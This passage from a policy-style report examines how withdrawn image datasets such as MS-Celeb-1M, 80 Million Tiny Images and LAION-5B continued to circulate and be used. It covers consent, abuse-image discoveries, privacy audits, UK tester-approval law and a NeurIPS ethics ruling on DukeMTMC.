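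A later study found only four projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 Peng and colleagues had found, and concluded that the number of systems using withdrawn datasets was falling. The comparison is weak evidence of a decline because the two groups searched for different things. Peng and colleagues followed links from papers that used each model, then searched GitHub for the model's name, while the later study searched for the dataset's name. A repository called "InsightFace-tensorflow" turns up easily in a search for the model, but may not turn up in a search for "MS-Celeb-1M", especially if its developer calls the training data "ms1m". Neither search was exhaustive, and Peng and colleagues looked at only the first ten GitHub results for each type of model.

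### Are people in the training data easier to recognise?

Some researchers used the faces to study the harm that face recognition can do. The University of Waterloo study mentioned earlier, by Dulhanty and Wong, asked whether a model is better at recognising the people it trained on. They took an ArcFace model trained on MS1M-RetinaFace and tested it as follows:

1. They compared the names in the training data with those in VGGFace2, another withdrawn face dataset. They found 5,902 people who were in both and 3,229 who were only in VGGFace2.
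2. They drew 1,000 people at random from each group, half of them women, and took 50 VGGFace2 photos of each person.
3. They hid one photo of a person among about a million photos of other people, taken from MegaFace.
4. They searched this collection with each of the person's other 49 photos and recorded whether the hidden photo came first. They repeated this with every photo as the hidden one, for a total of 2.45 million searches per group.

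| Hidden photo came first | In the training data | Not in the training data | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 79.71% | 75.73% | 4.0 |
| Men | 78.50% | 77.30% | 1.2 |
| Women | 80.93% | 74.17% | 6.8 |

The gap is mostly among women. Dulhanty and Wong suggest that the training data may contain fewer women, so that the model performs less well on women outside that data. They tested only one model, and the groups may differ in other ways. For instance, people in both datasets might be more famous and have better photographs. Anyone whose name is spelled differently in the two datasets would end up in the wrong group, which would tend to make the gap look smaller than it is.

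Dulhanty and Wong call the result "highly problematic" because none of the major open face datasets obtained informed consent. The second column of figures matters more for what consent can achieve, because it shows that the model found the right photo among a million about three times out of four even for people it had never trained on. If Microsoft had left out everyone who objected, those people would have been only slightly harder to recognise, as long as enough others remained to train a good model. Most of the risk from such a model falls on people who aren't in the training data, so a consent rule would not have covered them.

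### A privacy benchmark made from scraped faces

In 2026 Wei and colleagues published a benchmark for face de-identification, which means altering a picture so that a program can no longer tell who it shows, while keeping other information such as age, expression or gaze. They wanted to compare methods that earlier researchers had tested on different datasets with different scores. To get enough varied faces, they pooled WebFace42M, Glint360K, MS1MV2 and MegaFace and narrowed them down:

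| Stage | Images | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the four datasets | 69.55 million | 3.12 million |
| Remove unusable pictures and duplicate people; sharpen small images | 20.58 million | 701,810 |
| Remove pictures of poor quality | 8.69 million | 640,035 |
| Balance by gender and ethnicity | 99,928 | 2,069 |

They then tested 12 de-identification methods against face recognition models set to wrongly match two different people once in a thousand comparisons. Three methods hid the identity in 93 to 96% of pictures, seven in at most 27%, and two in none. This is useful to anyone who might rely on these tools, since most of them would give a false sense of security.

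The benchmark takes test faces from MS-Celeb-1M and also uses recognition models trained on versions of it. Of the three models, one was trained on MS1MV2, another on MS1MV3, which judging by its name is a further cleaned version, and the third on Glint360K. Some of the people in the test may therefore have been in the models' training data. If Dulhanty and Wong's result applies here, that would make the de-identification methods look slightly worse than they would be for people the models weren't trained on, though a gap of a few points couldn't explain why nine of them did so badly.

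In an appendix on licences, Wei and colleagues write that all four source datasets are for research only, that each licence permits "derivative processing", and that none forbids sharing lists of files. They release only scripts and a list of the selected files, and expect users to get the images from "the original providers". They acknowledge that nobody in the datasets gave individual consent and that the collection of MS-Celeb-1M "has drawn community scrutiny", but they don't mention in the appendix that Microsoft withdrew it.

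Sharing a list instead of the pictures limits further copying, but the legal position is weaker than the appendix suggests. Microsoft's licence let researchers modify the data but barred them from distributing the result, so the makers of MS1MV2 apparently had no right to publish it and probably could not give others permission to use it. Borsukiewicz and colleagues also found in 2025 that neither WebFace42M nor the MegaFace training set, which is the same size as the one in the benchmark, was available from its creators. Unless that has changed, anyone who wants to rebuild the benchmark needs an old or unofficial copy.

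Wei and colleagues also describe the people in their sources as mostly public figures. That description doesn't fit MegaFace, which supplied about a fifth of the identities in the pool. According to Dulhanty and Wong, MegaFace's pictures come from personal Flickr accounts and show people who aren't celebrities.

### Is protective research a good enough reason?

Dulhanty and Wong disclosed that Microsoft had taken the dataset down, and argued that they needed a leading model trained on a large dataset if their results were to apply to commercial systems. This is a fairly clear case of audit use, because they wanted to know how collecting these faces had affected the people pictured, and they could find out only from a model whose training data they could check. A lab could measure the effect of inclusion more reliably by recruiting volunteers and choosing at random whose photos to train on,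 but that wouldn't show how well an existing model recognises people who never agreed to be in its training data.

The case for the de-identification benchmark is weaker, because its question isn't about these datasets. A privacy tool has to work against the face recognition models people use, so it makes sense to test it against models trained on scraped faces, but that doesn't justify using scraped faces as the test pictures. The scoring method doesn't need labeled pictures, and the final set contains only 2,069 people. A well-funded project could plausibly recruit that many, although getting dozens of varied photos of each and a similar balance of ethnic groups would be expensive. Synthetic faces are another possible substitute.

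The benchmark probably does little additional harm to any one person. The pictures were already in circulation, the list of files is of little use without them, and Wei and colleagues limit the release to research and offer to remove people on request. But people can only ask for removal if they know they are in the benchmark, and the people the Financial Times reached in 2019 didn't know they were in MS-Celeb-1M. A new benchmark also gives researchers a new reason to look for copies of the source datasets, as the comparison tables do for the Duke data.

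Wei and colleagues got informed consent from the 24 adults they recruited to judge whether altered pictures still looked like the same person. They told these participants what the study involved and let them quit at any time by closing the page. The consent screen explained that the faces belonged to real people and came from public research datasets used "under their stated licences", but it didn't mention that those people hadn't been asked for their consent.

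## 80 Million Tiny Images: a withdrawal with a clear notice

Duke's dataset website stopped working without explanation, and Microsoft said only that a contest had ended. People who kept using those datasets could fairly say that nobody had asked them to stop. The withdrawal notice for 80 Million Tiny Images included that request. If vague notices are the main reason withdrawals fail, this one should have worked much better.

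### Slurs as labels

*80 million tiny images*, by Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, describes a collection of 79,302,017 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers took about 75,000 nouns from WordNet, the word database behind ImageNet's categories. A program entered each noun into several image search engines and saved the results with the noun as their label. It typically collected 1,000 to 2,500 pictures per noun, according to *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), and many didn't match their labels.

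WordNet contains slurs, so the program searched for those too. In 2020 Prabhu and Birhane published examples of the results. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported that nearly 2,000 pictures had the N-word as their label, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". Prabhu and Birhane also objected that nobody in the pictures had consented. According to the creators' article, 23% of the images, or about 18 million, had people in them.

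### What the letter said

The Register, a technology news site, told the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) about these findings in late June 2020. The creators took the dataset offline that week and posted a letter on its web page. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) reprinted the main part. In the letter, they apologised, blamed the automated use of WordNet's nouns, and said the dataset would not go back online. They asked other researchers to "refrain from using it in future and also delete any existing copies".

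The letter also explains why the creators didn't clean the data instead. The dataset has too many pictures, and they are so small that people often can't tell what they show, so even a manual check couldn't guarantee removing every offensive image. At one second per picture, one person working eight hours a day would need about 2,750 days to look through the whole dataset.

Withdrawing the whole dataset went further than the critics had asked. Birhane writes that she and Prabhu wanted the creators to remove the offensive categories, as ImageNet's team had planned to do, and that the decision to retire the dataset "raises its own sets of questions". One is how anyone can audit the dataset now, since the letter's request to delete all copies makes no exception for audits.

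The letter is less clear on two other points that matter for what researchers did next. Its reasons all concern offensive content, although the critics had also complained about consent. It also doesn't say whether a subset of the pictures counts as a copy.

### What other creators told their users

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) compares how creators handled several dataset withdrawals, then proposes a standard procedure. One case is MegaFace, the Flickr collection that Dulhanty and Wong used. Another is HRT Transgender, a face dataset based on YouTube videos of transgender people and made without their consent.

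| Dataset | Its website after the withdrawal | Reason the creators gave |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Images | Letter announcing the withdrawal | Offensive labels and pictures that nobody could reliably remove |
| MegaFace | Statement that distribution had ended | The contest had met its goals, and upkeep was a burden |
| MS-Celeb-1M | No explanation; contest page not updated | "The research challenge is over" (to a newspaper) |
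| DukeMTMC | Unreachable | Breach of the ethics board's terms (in a student newspaper) |
| HRT Transgender | "Not found" error | The dataset held only links to videos, and access had ended three years earlier (to The Verge) |

Only the creators of Tiny Images told people to stop using the data. MegaFace's statement is public and easy to find, but someone who already had the files could read it and see no reason to delete them. The statement appeared shortly after a New York Times investigation suggested that the dataset might violate an Illinois biometric privacy law, but it did not give that possible violation as a reason for the withdrawal.

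Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face recognition benchmark released in 2007, took the milder step of adding a disclaimer in 2019 and stayed online. The disclaimer says that nobody should use the benchmark to conclude that a program is suitable for commercial purposes, partly because it includes few people from some groups.

By then companies had been using it that way for years. Peng and colleagues found from archived versions of the benchmark's results page that only 3 of the 38 results added before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. The technology had become good enough to sell, with the best score on the easiest version of the test rising from 84.5% in 2010 to 99.9%. This growth in commercial use explains why the creators saw a need for a disclaimer, but we can't tell from these figures whether it worked, since many of the later results may date from before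 2019. Peng and colleagues also found four commercial systems whose makers still advertised their scores. The disclaimer has no legal force, because the creators never issued a licence. Refusing to list commercial results on their own page would probably have had more effect.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 stayed online

Most people who have used pictures from Tiny Images got them through CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets derived from it in 2009. Each has 60,000 pictures. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) notes that they are small enough for quick experiments, which has made them among the most popular benchmarks in computer vision. Nobody withdrew either dataset.

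This is defensible by the letter's own reasoning. CIFAR-10's creators paid students to look at and relabel its pictures, then checked their work. The students also labelled CIFAR-100. So people have inspected these pictures, and the labels no longer contain the slurs.

Consent matters more for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, whose ten categories are all animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories in 20 groups, and *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) lists "people" as one of the groups. Each group has five categories of 600 pictures, so CIFAR-100 contains 3,000 pictures of people, who consented no more than anyone else in Tiny Images did. The harm to them is probably small, because a face in a 32-pixel picture is hard to recognise. But if lack of consent had been one of the stated reasons for the withdrawal, the makers of CIFAR-100 would have had to explain why they were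 keeping this group.

Researchers still use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 heavily. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) reviewed 56 papers on ways of altering images for training or testing. CIFAR-100 accounted for 11.3% of dataset use and CIFAR-10 for 10.3%, behind only the main ImageNet subset at 18.6%.

Some of these researchers know the history. In *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs*, Balachandran and Prashant (2026) use CIFAR-100 to study how small models can learn from large ones. Under "known limitations" they report that the creators of Tiny Images withdrew it over derogatory categories and offensive images. They chose CIFAR-100 anyway because it suited their computing budget. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (November 2026) traces both CIFAR datasets to Tiny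 Images and names the seven search engines that supplied the pictures, but its description of the data does not mention the withdrawal.

### Half a million extra pictures for robustness research

The notice was more relevant to researchers who used Tiny Images directly, some of whom worked on the reliability of AI. One problem they worked on is that an attacker can make a program misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training counters this by making such changes during training, so that the program learns to resist them. It needs a lot of pictures, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 for training.

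In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Yair Carmon and colleagues got more from Tiny Images:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. They used a classifier to pick out the 500,000 pictures in Tiny Images that looked most like CIFAR-10's categories without being in CIFAR-10 already.
3. They gave each picture the classifier's best guess as its label, known as a pseudo-label.
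4. They trained a new classifier on both sets of pictures to resist attacks.

The new classifier beat the best earlier ones by more than five percentage points on images altered to fool them. The method discards the original labels, so the slurs don't end up in the finished classifier. A researcher who read only the letter's complaint about derogatory categories might conclude that it didn't apply to this method, though the letter's request to stop using the data clearly covered it.

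It isn't clear whether Carmon and colleagues changed anything after the letter, but other groups were still using this kind of data in 2025. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) starts from the same 500,000 pictures and finds that a well-chosen fifth of them gives nearly as much protection. It calls their source "80M Tiny ImageNet", confusing Tiny Images with Tiny ImageNet, a different dataset that nobody withdrew, so a reader who looked up that name could easily miss the letter.

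*HALO* (2025), which presents a method for detecting unfamiliar pictures even under attack, leaves the extra Tiny Images pictures out of its main experiments. A side experiment adds pictures selected in Carmon's way, because a rival method had used them and the authors wanted to compare the two on equal terms. As with the Duke data, an old result gave a new group a reason to go back to the dataset.

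Synthetic pictures now give robustness researchers a good alternative to Tiny Images. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training* reports that the top method on the public leaderboard RobustBench trains on a few hundred million of them. A program can generate a million in about four hours on one high-end chip, so half a million would take about two hours. The pictures imitate CIFAR-10, so in a sense they still descend from Tiny Images, but nobody needs the withdrawn files to make them. The notice may have encouraged this change, but synthetic pictures also produce the best scores, so researchers would have had a reason to switch without it.

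### The filtered subset of 300,000 pictures

A classifier trained on animals and vehicles will normally label a photo of a teapot as one or the other, often with high confidence. *Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2019) reduces this problem by also training the classifier to have low confidence on a large set of unrelated pictures, which tends to lower its confidence on other unfamiliar pictures too. For classifiers trained on CIFAR, the unrelated pictures came from Tiny Images. This method doesn't need their labels either.

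The project's web page links to a mirror copy of the full dataset. For people who "do not want to use 80 Million Tiny Images", it also offers a "debiased" subset of 300,000 pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues made this subset by removing pictures that belong to the categories of CIFAR or two other test datasets, and pictures with "divisive metadata". Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source software, dates the last change to the project's files to October 2021, more than a year after the letter, so they had plenty of time to remove the mirror link.

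The subset addresses part of the criticism by leaving out pictures with the worst labels, and it lets people use the method without handling 79 million pictures. But filtering by label can't catch an offensive picture with a harmless label, which is why the creators didn't clean the dataset themselves. The subset also does nothing about consent. If people appear in it as often as in the full collection, about 69,000 of its pictures show people, though the filtering may have changed that share.

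Software then made the subset the easy choice. PyTorch-OOD, a free library for detecting unfamiliar inputs, can download the subset automatically and uses it as the standard example in its tutorial. For the full dataset, PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages* includes a warning that "the use of this dataset is discouraged by the authors" and refers readers to Prabhu and Birhane's critique. A link to a copy on the Internet Archive appears just above the warning. The warning is also milder than the letter, which asked people to delete their copies.

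One later paper, *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (September 2025), trains on "random 300K images" from Tiny Images, probably the same filtered file. It names only the full dataset as the source, so readers can't tell whether the authors used that file or drew their own sample from a copy of the original.

### How much did the notice change?

The letter seems to have changed what people say about Tiny Images more than whether they use it. A software library and at least one recent paper give the reasons for the withdrawal, which rarely happens with the Duke data. The filtered subset, probably also a response to the criticism, steers people away from the full collection. But the letter asked researchers to stop using the pictures and delete them, and none of these researchers did. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues listed Tiny Images among withdrawn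 datasets that people still widely circulated and used.

The letter didn't settle what to do about derivatives, which may be the main reason it had so little effect on them. It could have stated that CIFAR was acceptable because people had checked it, and that other subsets were not. Hendrycks and colleagues would then have known whether the 300,000 pictures were acceptable, and so would a reviewer who came across them in a submitted paper.

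Nobody seems to have counted how use of Tiny Images changed after the letter. Birhane's thesis says that Peng and colleagues studied the dataset but didn't count its uses. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reported more than 1,700 citations of the Tiny Images article by November of that year. But as with DukeMTMC, citations don't show who used the pictures, and the few papers from 2025 aren't enough to show how far use has fallen.

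For research on unfamiliar inputs, it would be useful and fairly easy to count how many papers still use Tiny Images, because papers in that field normally say which unrelated pictures they trained on. Someone could sort them by year into those that used the full dataset, the filtered subset or something else. It would be harder to tell what caused any decline. *HALO*'s main experiments, for instance, use unrelated pictures from a different source because they follow OpenOOD, a standard set of tests from 2022. Following OpenOOD would lead researchers to use that source instead of Tiny Images whether or not they had read the letter.

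## LAION-5B: cleaned and reissued after abuse images were found

In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that some of the entries in LAION-5B led to images of child sexual abuse. Its creators cleaned the dataset and put it back online, even though it has more than 70 times as many entries as Tiny Images, whose creators decided that 79 million pictures were too many to clean. The problem in LAION-5B was narrower. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is also a crime, so users had a much stronger reason to cooperate than people who had Duke's footage or Microsoft's face images.

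LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in 2022. The dataset is a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. Many of the images show people. Hundreds of academic projects have used the dataset, and the article that introduced it has been cited 1,331 times, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Companies used parts of it to train programs that make pictures from written descriptions, including Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen.

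### Why a list of links is hard to recall

LAION started from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It collected the address and attached description of each image, and used a program to discard entries whose description didn't match the image. The dataset is a table of addresses, descriptions, image sizes and a few automatic ratings, such as how likely an image is to be explicit. To train a model on the images, people run a program that downloads whatever is at each address.

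LAION-5B is a table of links, so LAION never had a file of pictures to take back. It can remove the table from its site, but people who already have a copy can keep downloading any pictures still online. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that no central authority hosts the data, which makes such a dataset hard to clean or to stop distributing. Downloaded copies also differ because links stop working over time. About 30% of the links that the Stanford researchers checked were already dead, so a lab that downloaded the pictures in 2022 may have many that an audit of the table can no longer find.

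One advantage of links for the people pictured is that deleting a photo from their own website stops later users of the list from getting it there. MS-Celeb-1M contained the images themselves, so everyone who downloaded it got all the faces in the file.

Correcting the list is also awkward, as David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, explained in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). Such datasets are usually kept in a system that records every change, so if LAION had deleted only the links to abuse images, the record of the deletion would have listed exactly those links.

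### The Stanford investigation

Thiel's group began work in about September 2023, after someone outside Stanford told them about suspicious content in the dataset and said nobody had acted on it. Thiel said the law bars researchers from searching for abuse images and requires them to report any they come across, which is partly why earlier suspicions about LAION-5B had remained anecdotal.

The Stanford group therefore relied on matching to find abuse images without viewing them, as outlined in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023; CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). Child protection organisations keep databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The group sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that can fetch a picture from a link and compare its fingerprint with those on file. The group then passed the matches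 to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that is permitted to look at such material and could rule out false alarms. The group also used fingerprints from an American organisation, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and software that estimates whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse.

Researchers found 3,226 suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The confirmed images were about one in six million entries, but anyone who had downloaded all the pictures would have had every one of these that was online at the time. Thiel's report concluded that even a copy made in late 2023 implied possession of thousands of illegal images. Thiel thought the true number was at least 30% higher because some links were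 dead, and had a "gut feeling" that it might be two to five times what had been found.

### How LAION repaired the list

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023 and told Fortune (2023) that it had "a zero tolerance policy for illegal content". Like the creators of Tiny Images, it asked users to delete their copies, but it also let them remove the suspected material themselves instead.

LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned about the report from a Bloomberg journalist a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, because a private warning would have let LAION take down the list before people learned from the news what was in it. But Thiel's source said they had already tried to get someone to act, and 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility of abuse images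 as early as 2021.

On 30 August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. Three organisations had supplied fingerprints of known or suspected abuse images:

| Supplier | Fingerprints supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |

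Some matches appeared on more than one list, and LAION removed 2,236 matching links in all. It had already computed fingerprints of the pictures in its dataset in 2023 for a different security purpose, so it could compare them with the lists without opening any links. To keep people from using the record of changes to find the abuse images, it also removed tens of millions of other entries, mostly ones its software had rated as probably explicit.

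LAION says that 2,236 is an upper limit and that it refutes claims of many thousands of links. The number is an upper limit only for images that these organisations already knew about by July 2024, and many of those links were probably dead. It doesn't measure how many unknown abuse images are in the list. LAION also used exact fingerprints, which stop matching if a website resizes or otherwise alters a picture, so it may have missed altered copies of known images.

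The table shows that the two charities' lists together account for at most 1,147 of the removed links, so at least 1,089, nearly half, came only from Stanford's list. That list included unconfirmed suspicions, so some of those links may have been harmless. LAION now advises other dataset makers to get match lists from child protection organisations, but on this evidence they would be wise to pay for an audit too.

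The reissue looks better designed than any of the earlier withdrawals to get people to stop using the old data. Researchers who switch to Re-LAION-5B lose a small percentage of the links and no longer have to worry about the known illegal ones, whereas those who gave up DukeMTMC lost a benchmark. People with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete whatever the new list lacks, though nobody seems to have measured how many have done so.

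### Old copies and trained models

Each user has to carry out the repair. LAION doesn't know who has the pictures and can't check whether they deleted any. The threat of prosecution gives users a reason to comply, but Thiel said nobody was sure how the law would treat a lab with a thousand abuse images among billions of files, since the laws mostly concern people who collect such images on purpose.

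Cleaning the list also didn't change the models people had already trained. Thiel thought most of the harm came from these, especially Stable Diffusion 1.5, and estimated that people had built thousands of other models on it. In at least five cases in the months before the report, people had apparently used related models to make sexual images of schoolchildren. As with face recognition, most of the people at risk were bystanders, who could be harmed even if their pictures weren't in the training data.

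It is also unclear how much the abuse images affected what the models can do. Thiel judged in the report that they probably had some influence, but that a model might be able to produce such pictures without them. If so, a developer can't show that a model is safe just by showing its training data contained no known abuse images.

The report recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face around the time of the reissue. This removed one source of the model, but without an order to delete trained models, everyone who had downloaded it could keep it.

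### Identity documents, résumés and faces

LAION removed few links for other privacy reasons. Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to pictures that might contain private information about children, and LAION removed all of them, although it could confirm only some. But *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a person found their medical records through LAION-5B, someone from LAION replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible.

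Hong and colleagues' audit of a successor, DataComp CommonPool, suggests how much personal data such a list can contain. Another research team released CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion links and captions, in April 2023. Like LAION-5B, it comes from Common Crawl, and its creators say the two overlap substantially. The audit's exact numbers don't apply to LAION-5B, but there is little reason to think the older list was much cleaner.

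The auditors downloaded a random thousandth of the collection, or 12.8 million entries, in April 2025. They used software to read text in the pictures and to flag names, numbers and keywords, then checked flagged pictures by eye. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates, some of them children's. The software flagged possible government identity numbers in about 4,100 captions and 2,800 pictures, but many of its detections were false alarms, so these figures are not a count of documents.

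They counted résumés more carefully:

| Step | Pictures left |
|---|---|
| Keyword search finds a possible résumé or cover letter, and the picture still downloads | 3,634 |
| A person confirms that it is legible and not obviously fake | 805 |
| At least three details match a real person's public profile or news coverage | 168 |

Scaling this up to the whole collection gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 résumés of real people. This is probably an underestimate, because the search missed some résumés and many people have no public profile. Some résumés listed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children. People may have posted their own résumés to find work, but 20 of the 168 appeared on more than one image-hosting site, so deleting the original wouldn't necessarily have removed every copy.

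CommonPool's creators tried to protect people by running a face detector over the pictures. The standard download program blurs every face the detector found, unless the user turns this off. To test the detector, Hong and colleagues ran a second one, from Amazon, on 100,000 random entries. It found a face in 1,445 pictures where the original had found none. The auditors checked these pictures and counted 854 with real human faces, which implies that the program leaves faces unblurred in between 100 and 119 million pictures in the full collection. Most of these faces are tiny and would be hard to recognise. The blurring may also create a risk, because the list has to include the position of every face the detector found, and anyone can use those positions to extract the faces.

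The download also showed that deleting pictures at the source works only partly. Two years after CommonPool's creation, 21.4% of the picture links failed. About a fifth of those failures happened because websites refused access, so some owners had blocked new users. However, the captions stayed in the list, and earlier users kept the pictures they had already downloaded. The DataComp collections, including smaller versions of CommonPool, had been downloaded 2.2 million times.

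U.S. law gives the people in these pictures little help. Hong and colleagues point out that privacy laws in California and Oregon exempt some "publicly available" information, much as the Common Rule does, although a leaked document wouldn't normally qualify. European data protection law has no such general exemption. The auditors' ethics board decided that their study wasn't human-subjects research because the data came from the web, even though the auditors matched résumés to named people's profiles. They still took the precautions of keeping the pictures on a secure server and changing details in the examples they published.

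### Abuse images in a dataset for building nudity filters

Researchers used NudeNet, a smaller dataset of more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image-hosting sites and pornography sites, to build programs that detect nudity, which websites need for moderation. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that the dataset contained nearly 680 pictures that the centre knew or suspected were abuse images or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed victims whom the authorities had identified or already knew about. The centre searched only for known material, so there may have been more.

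More than 250 academic works had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. The centre looked at 50 of these and found that 13 used the pictures and 29 used the classifier. We don't know how it chose the 50, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. Researchers who used only the classifier probably never had the illegal pictures, and, as with MS-Celeb-1M, deleting the dataset wouldn't have affected their work.

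The pictures had been on Academic Torrents since June 2019. After the centre sent a removal notice, the ones it had identified were no longer available there. The site still lists the cropped images from DukeMTMC. Apparently a legal demand can get images removed when the wishes of a dataset's creator don't, at least on a site whose administrators respond.

The centre also wants ethics boards to ask where training data comes from and to require reasonable steps to keep abuse images out. This would be a good use of a board, because before a student downloads anything, the board could ask for evidence that the data had been checked. But boards would need to ask everyone who works with scraped pictures, including people whose projects, like the CommonPool audit, don't count as human-subjects research.

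### Legal permission to test image generators

Earlier withdrawals raised the possibility of an exception for audit use. A dataset's creator can't grant one for images of child abuse, because it can't make possessing them legal. Consent doesn't solve the problem either, since a child can't consent to abuse or to research on images of it. An ethics board can waive the consent requirement under the Common Rule, but criminal law still applies.

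Thiel's group got around this by letting authorised organisations handle the images. That works for a dataset, where the aim is to find pictures somebody has already identified, but it works less well for testing an image generator, which makes new pictures that aren't on any match list. A tester who checks whether a model can produce abuse images may have committed a crime if it does. According to a memorandum on the UK Parliament website, companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they try to run such tests, so they can't tell when their safeguards fail.

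The British government responded by letting ministers approve testers. In November 2025, Hanson (2025) announced a "technology testing defence" in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. It covered child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that ministers could change the list of offences covered, and that the governments of Scotland and Northern Ireland wanted the defence to apply there too. The defence became part of the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026.

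The same Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says this is aimed at offenders who adapt models for the purpose, not at ordinary AI developers. Under the testing defence, a minister can permit "relevant organisations" to possess such a generator for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what it can do in order to prevent crime. A researcher with good intentions is therefore not covered by the defence unless their organisation has permission first.

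Britain hadn't finished putting this into effect by the second half of 2026. Only some parts of the Act took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In August, the official text of the new offence, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, was still labelled "prospective", meaning it wasn't in force. No list of approved testers seems to have appeared. The delay doesn't make testing legally safer, because creating or possessing AI-generated abuse images was already illegal in Britain.

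Ministers also have a new power to impose duties on AI services to reduce illegal content. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 17* (2026) requires ministers to report on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have put draft regulations before Parliament by then. Approving testers before imposing these duties would make sense, since a company can't easily show that its safeguards work if it isn't allowed to test them.

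The United States seems to have no comparable system for approving testers, and its law is less clear about pictures that don't show a real child. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that Congress couldn't impose a general ban on sexual images made without real children, though obscene ones can still be illegal. British law treats realistic AI-generated images much like photographs, and Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that a US court's ruling on AI-generated abuse images wouldn't stand in Britain. This difference does little to help an American company that wants to test a model, because the company can't know in advance whether the model will produce a picture that is obscene or resembles a real child.

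A permission system like Britain's limits how many people handle the material, which matters to victims whose pictures keep circulating. Its weakness is that the government decides who gets permission. The problems in LAION-5B were found because the list was open and an outsider, after failing to get others to act, found a university group that would. If ministers approve only AI companies and official bodies, testing will depend on the government's priorities and on the organisations with the most to lose from a bad result. Approving a few independent groups as well would reduce that risk without opening the tests to everyone. Those groups should have to publish how often safeguards fail, but not how to defeat them.

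## Conference bans, registries and deletion orders

A dataset's creators have little power over people who already have the files, unless those people risk prosecution, as LAION's users did. Conferences have more power because AI researchers publish much of their best-known work at them, and the organisers can reject a paper over its data.

### The paper that had to drop its Duke results

In 2020, three researchers at Zhejiang University in China submitted a paper on person re-identification to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. During training, a program learns to push pictures of different people apart even when they wear nearly the same clothes, which can stop it from grouping pictures of one person together. The researchers tested their solution to this problem on two datasets, Market-1501 and DukeMTMC-reID. All four reviewers ended up in favour of the paper, according to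 NeurIPS's page on its decision, *The Dilemma of TriHard Loss and an Element-Weighted TriHard Loss* (2020). None of them mentioned in their published reviews that Duke had taken its data offline the year before.

During the reviewers' final discussion, a separate ethics review examined the use of DukeMTMC. The ethics reviewers objected that some students probably hadn't known they were being filmed and had little power to oppose something their own university was doing. They added that the authors might not have known about the problem, since other papers used the data uncritically and awareness might vary by country. The ethics panel recommended that no accepted NeurIPS paper use the dataset.

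The area chair, who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, proposed a conditional acceptance, an outcome that NeurIPS reserved for papers with ethical issues. The final version had to

- remove all results on DukeMTMC;
- make clear that Duke had taken the dataset down and that people should no longer use it; and
- reproduce all the original contributions and results on other datasets.

The conference's program chairs later noted that they had checked the final version against these conditions and fully accepted it. The published version, *The Dilemma of TriHard Loss and an Element-Weighted TriHard Loss* by Lv, Gu and Liu, replaces the Duke results with results on MSMT17, a larger dataset that one reviewer had suggested anyway. The change may have helped the paper, since on one of the two standard systems tested, the new method raised the main accuracy score by 4.6 points on MSMT17,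 compared with 2.8 on Market-1501.

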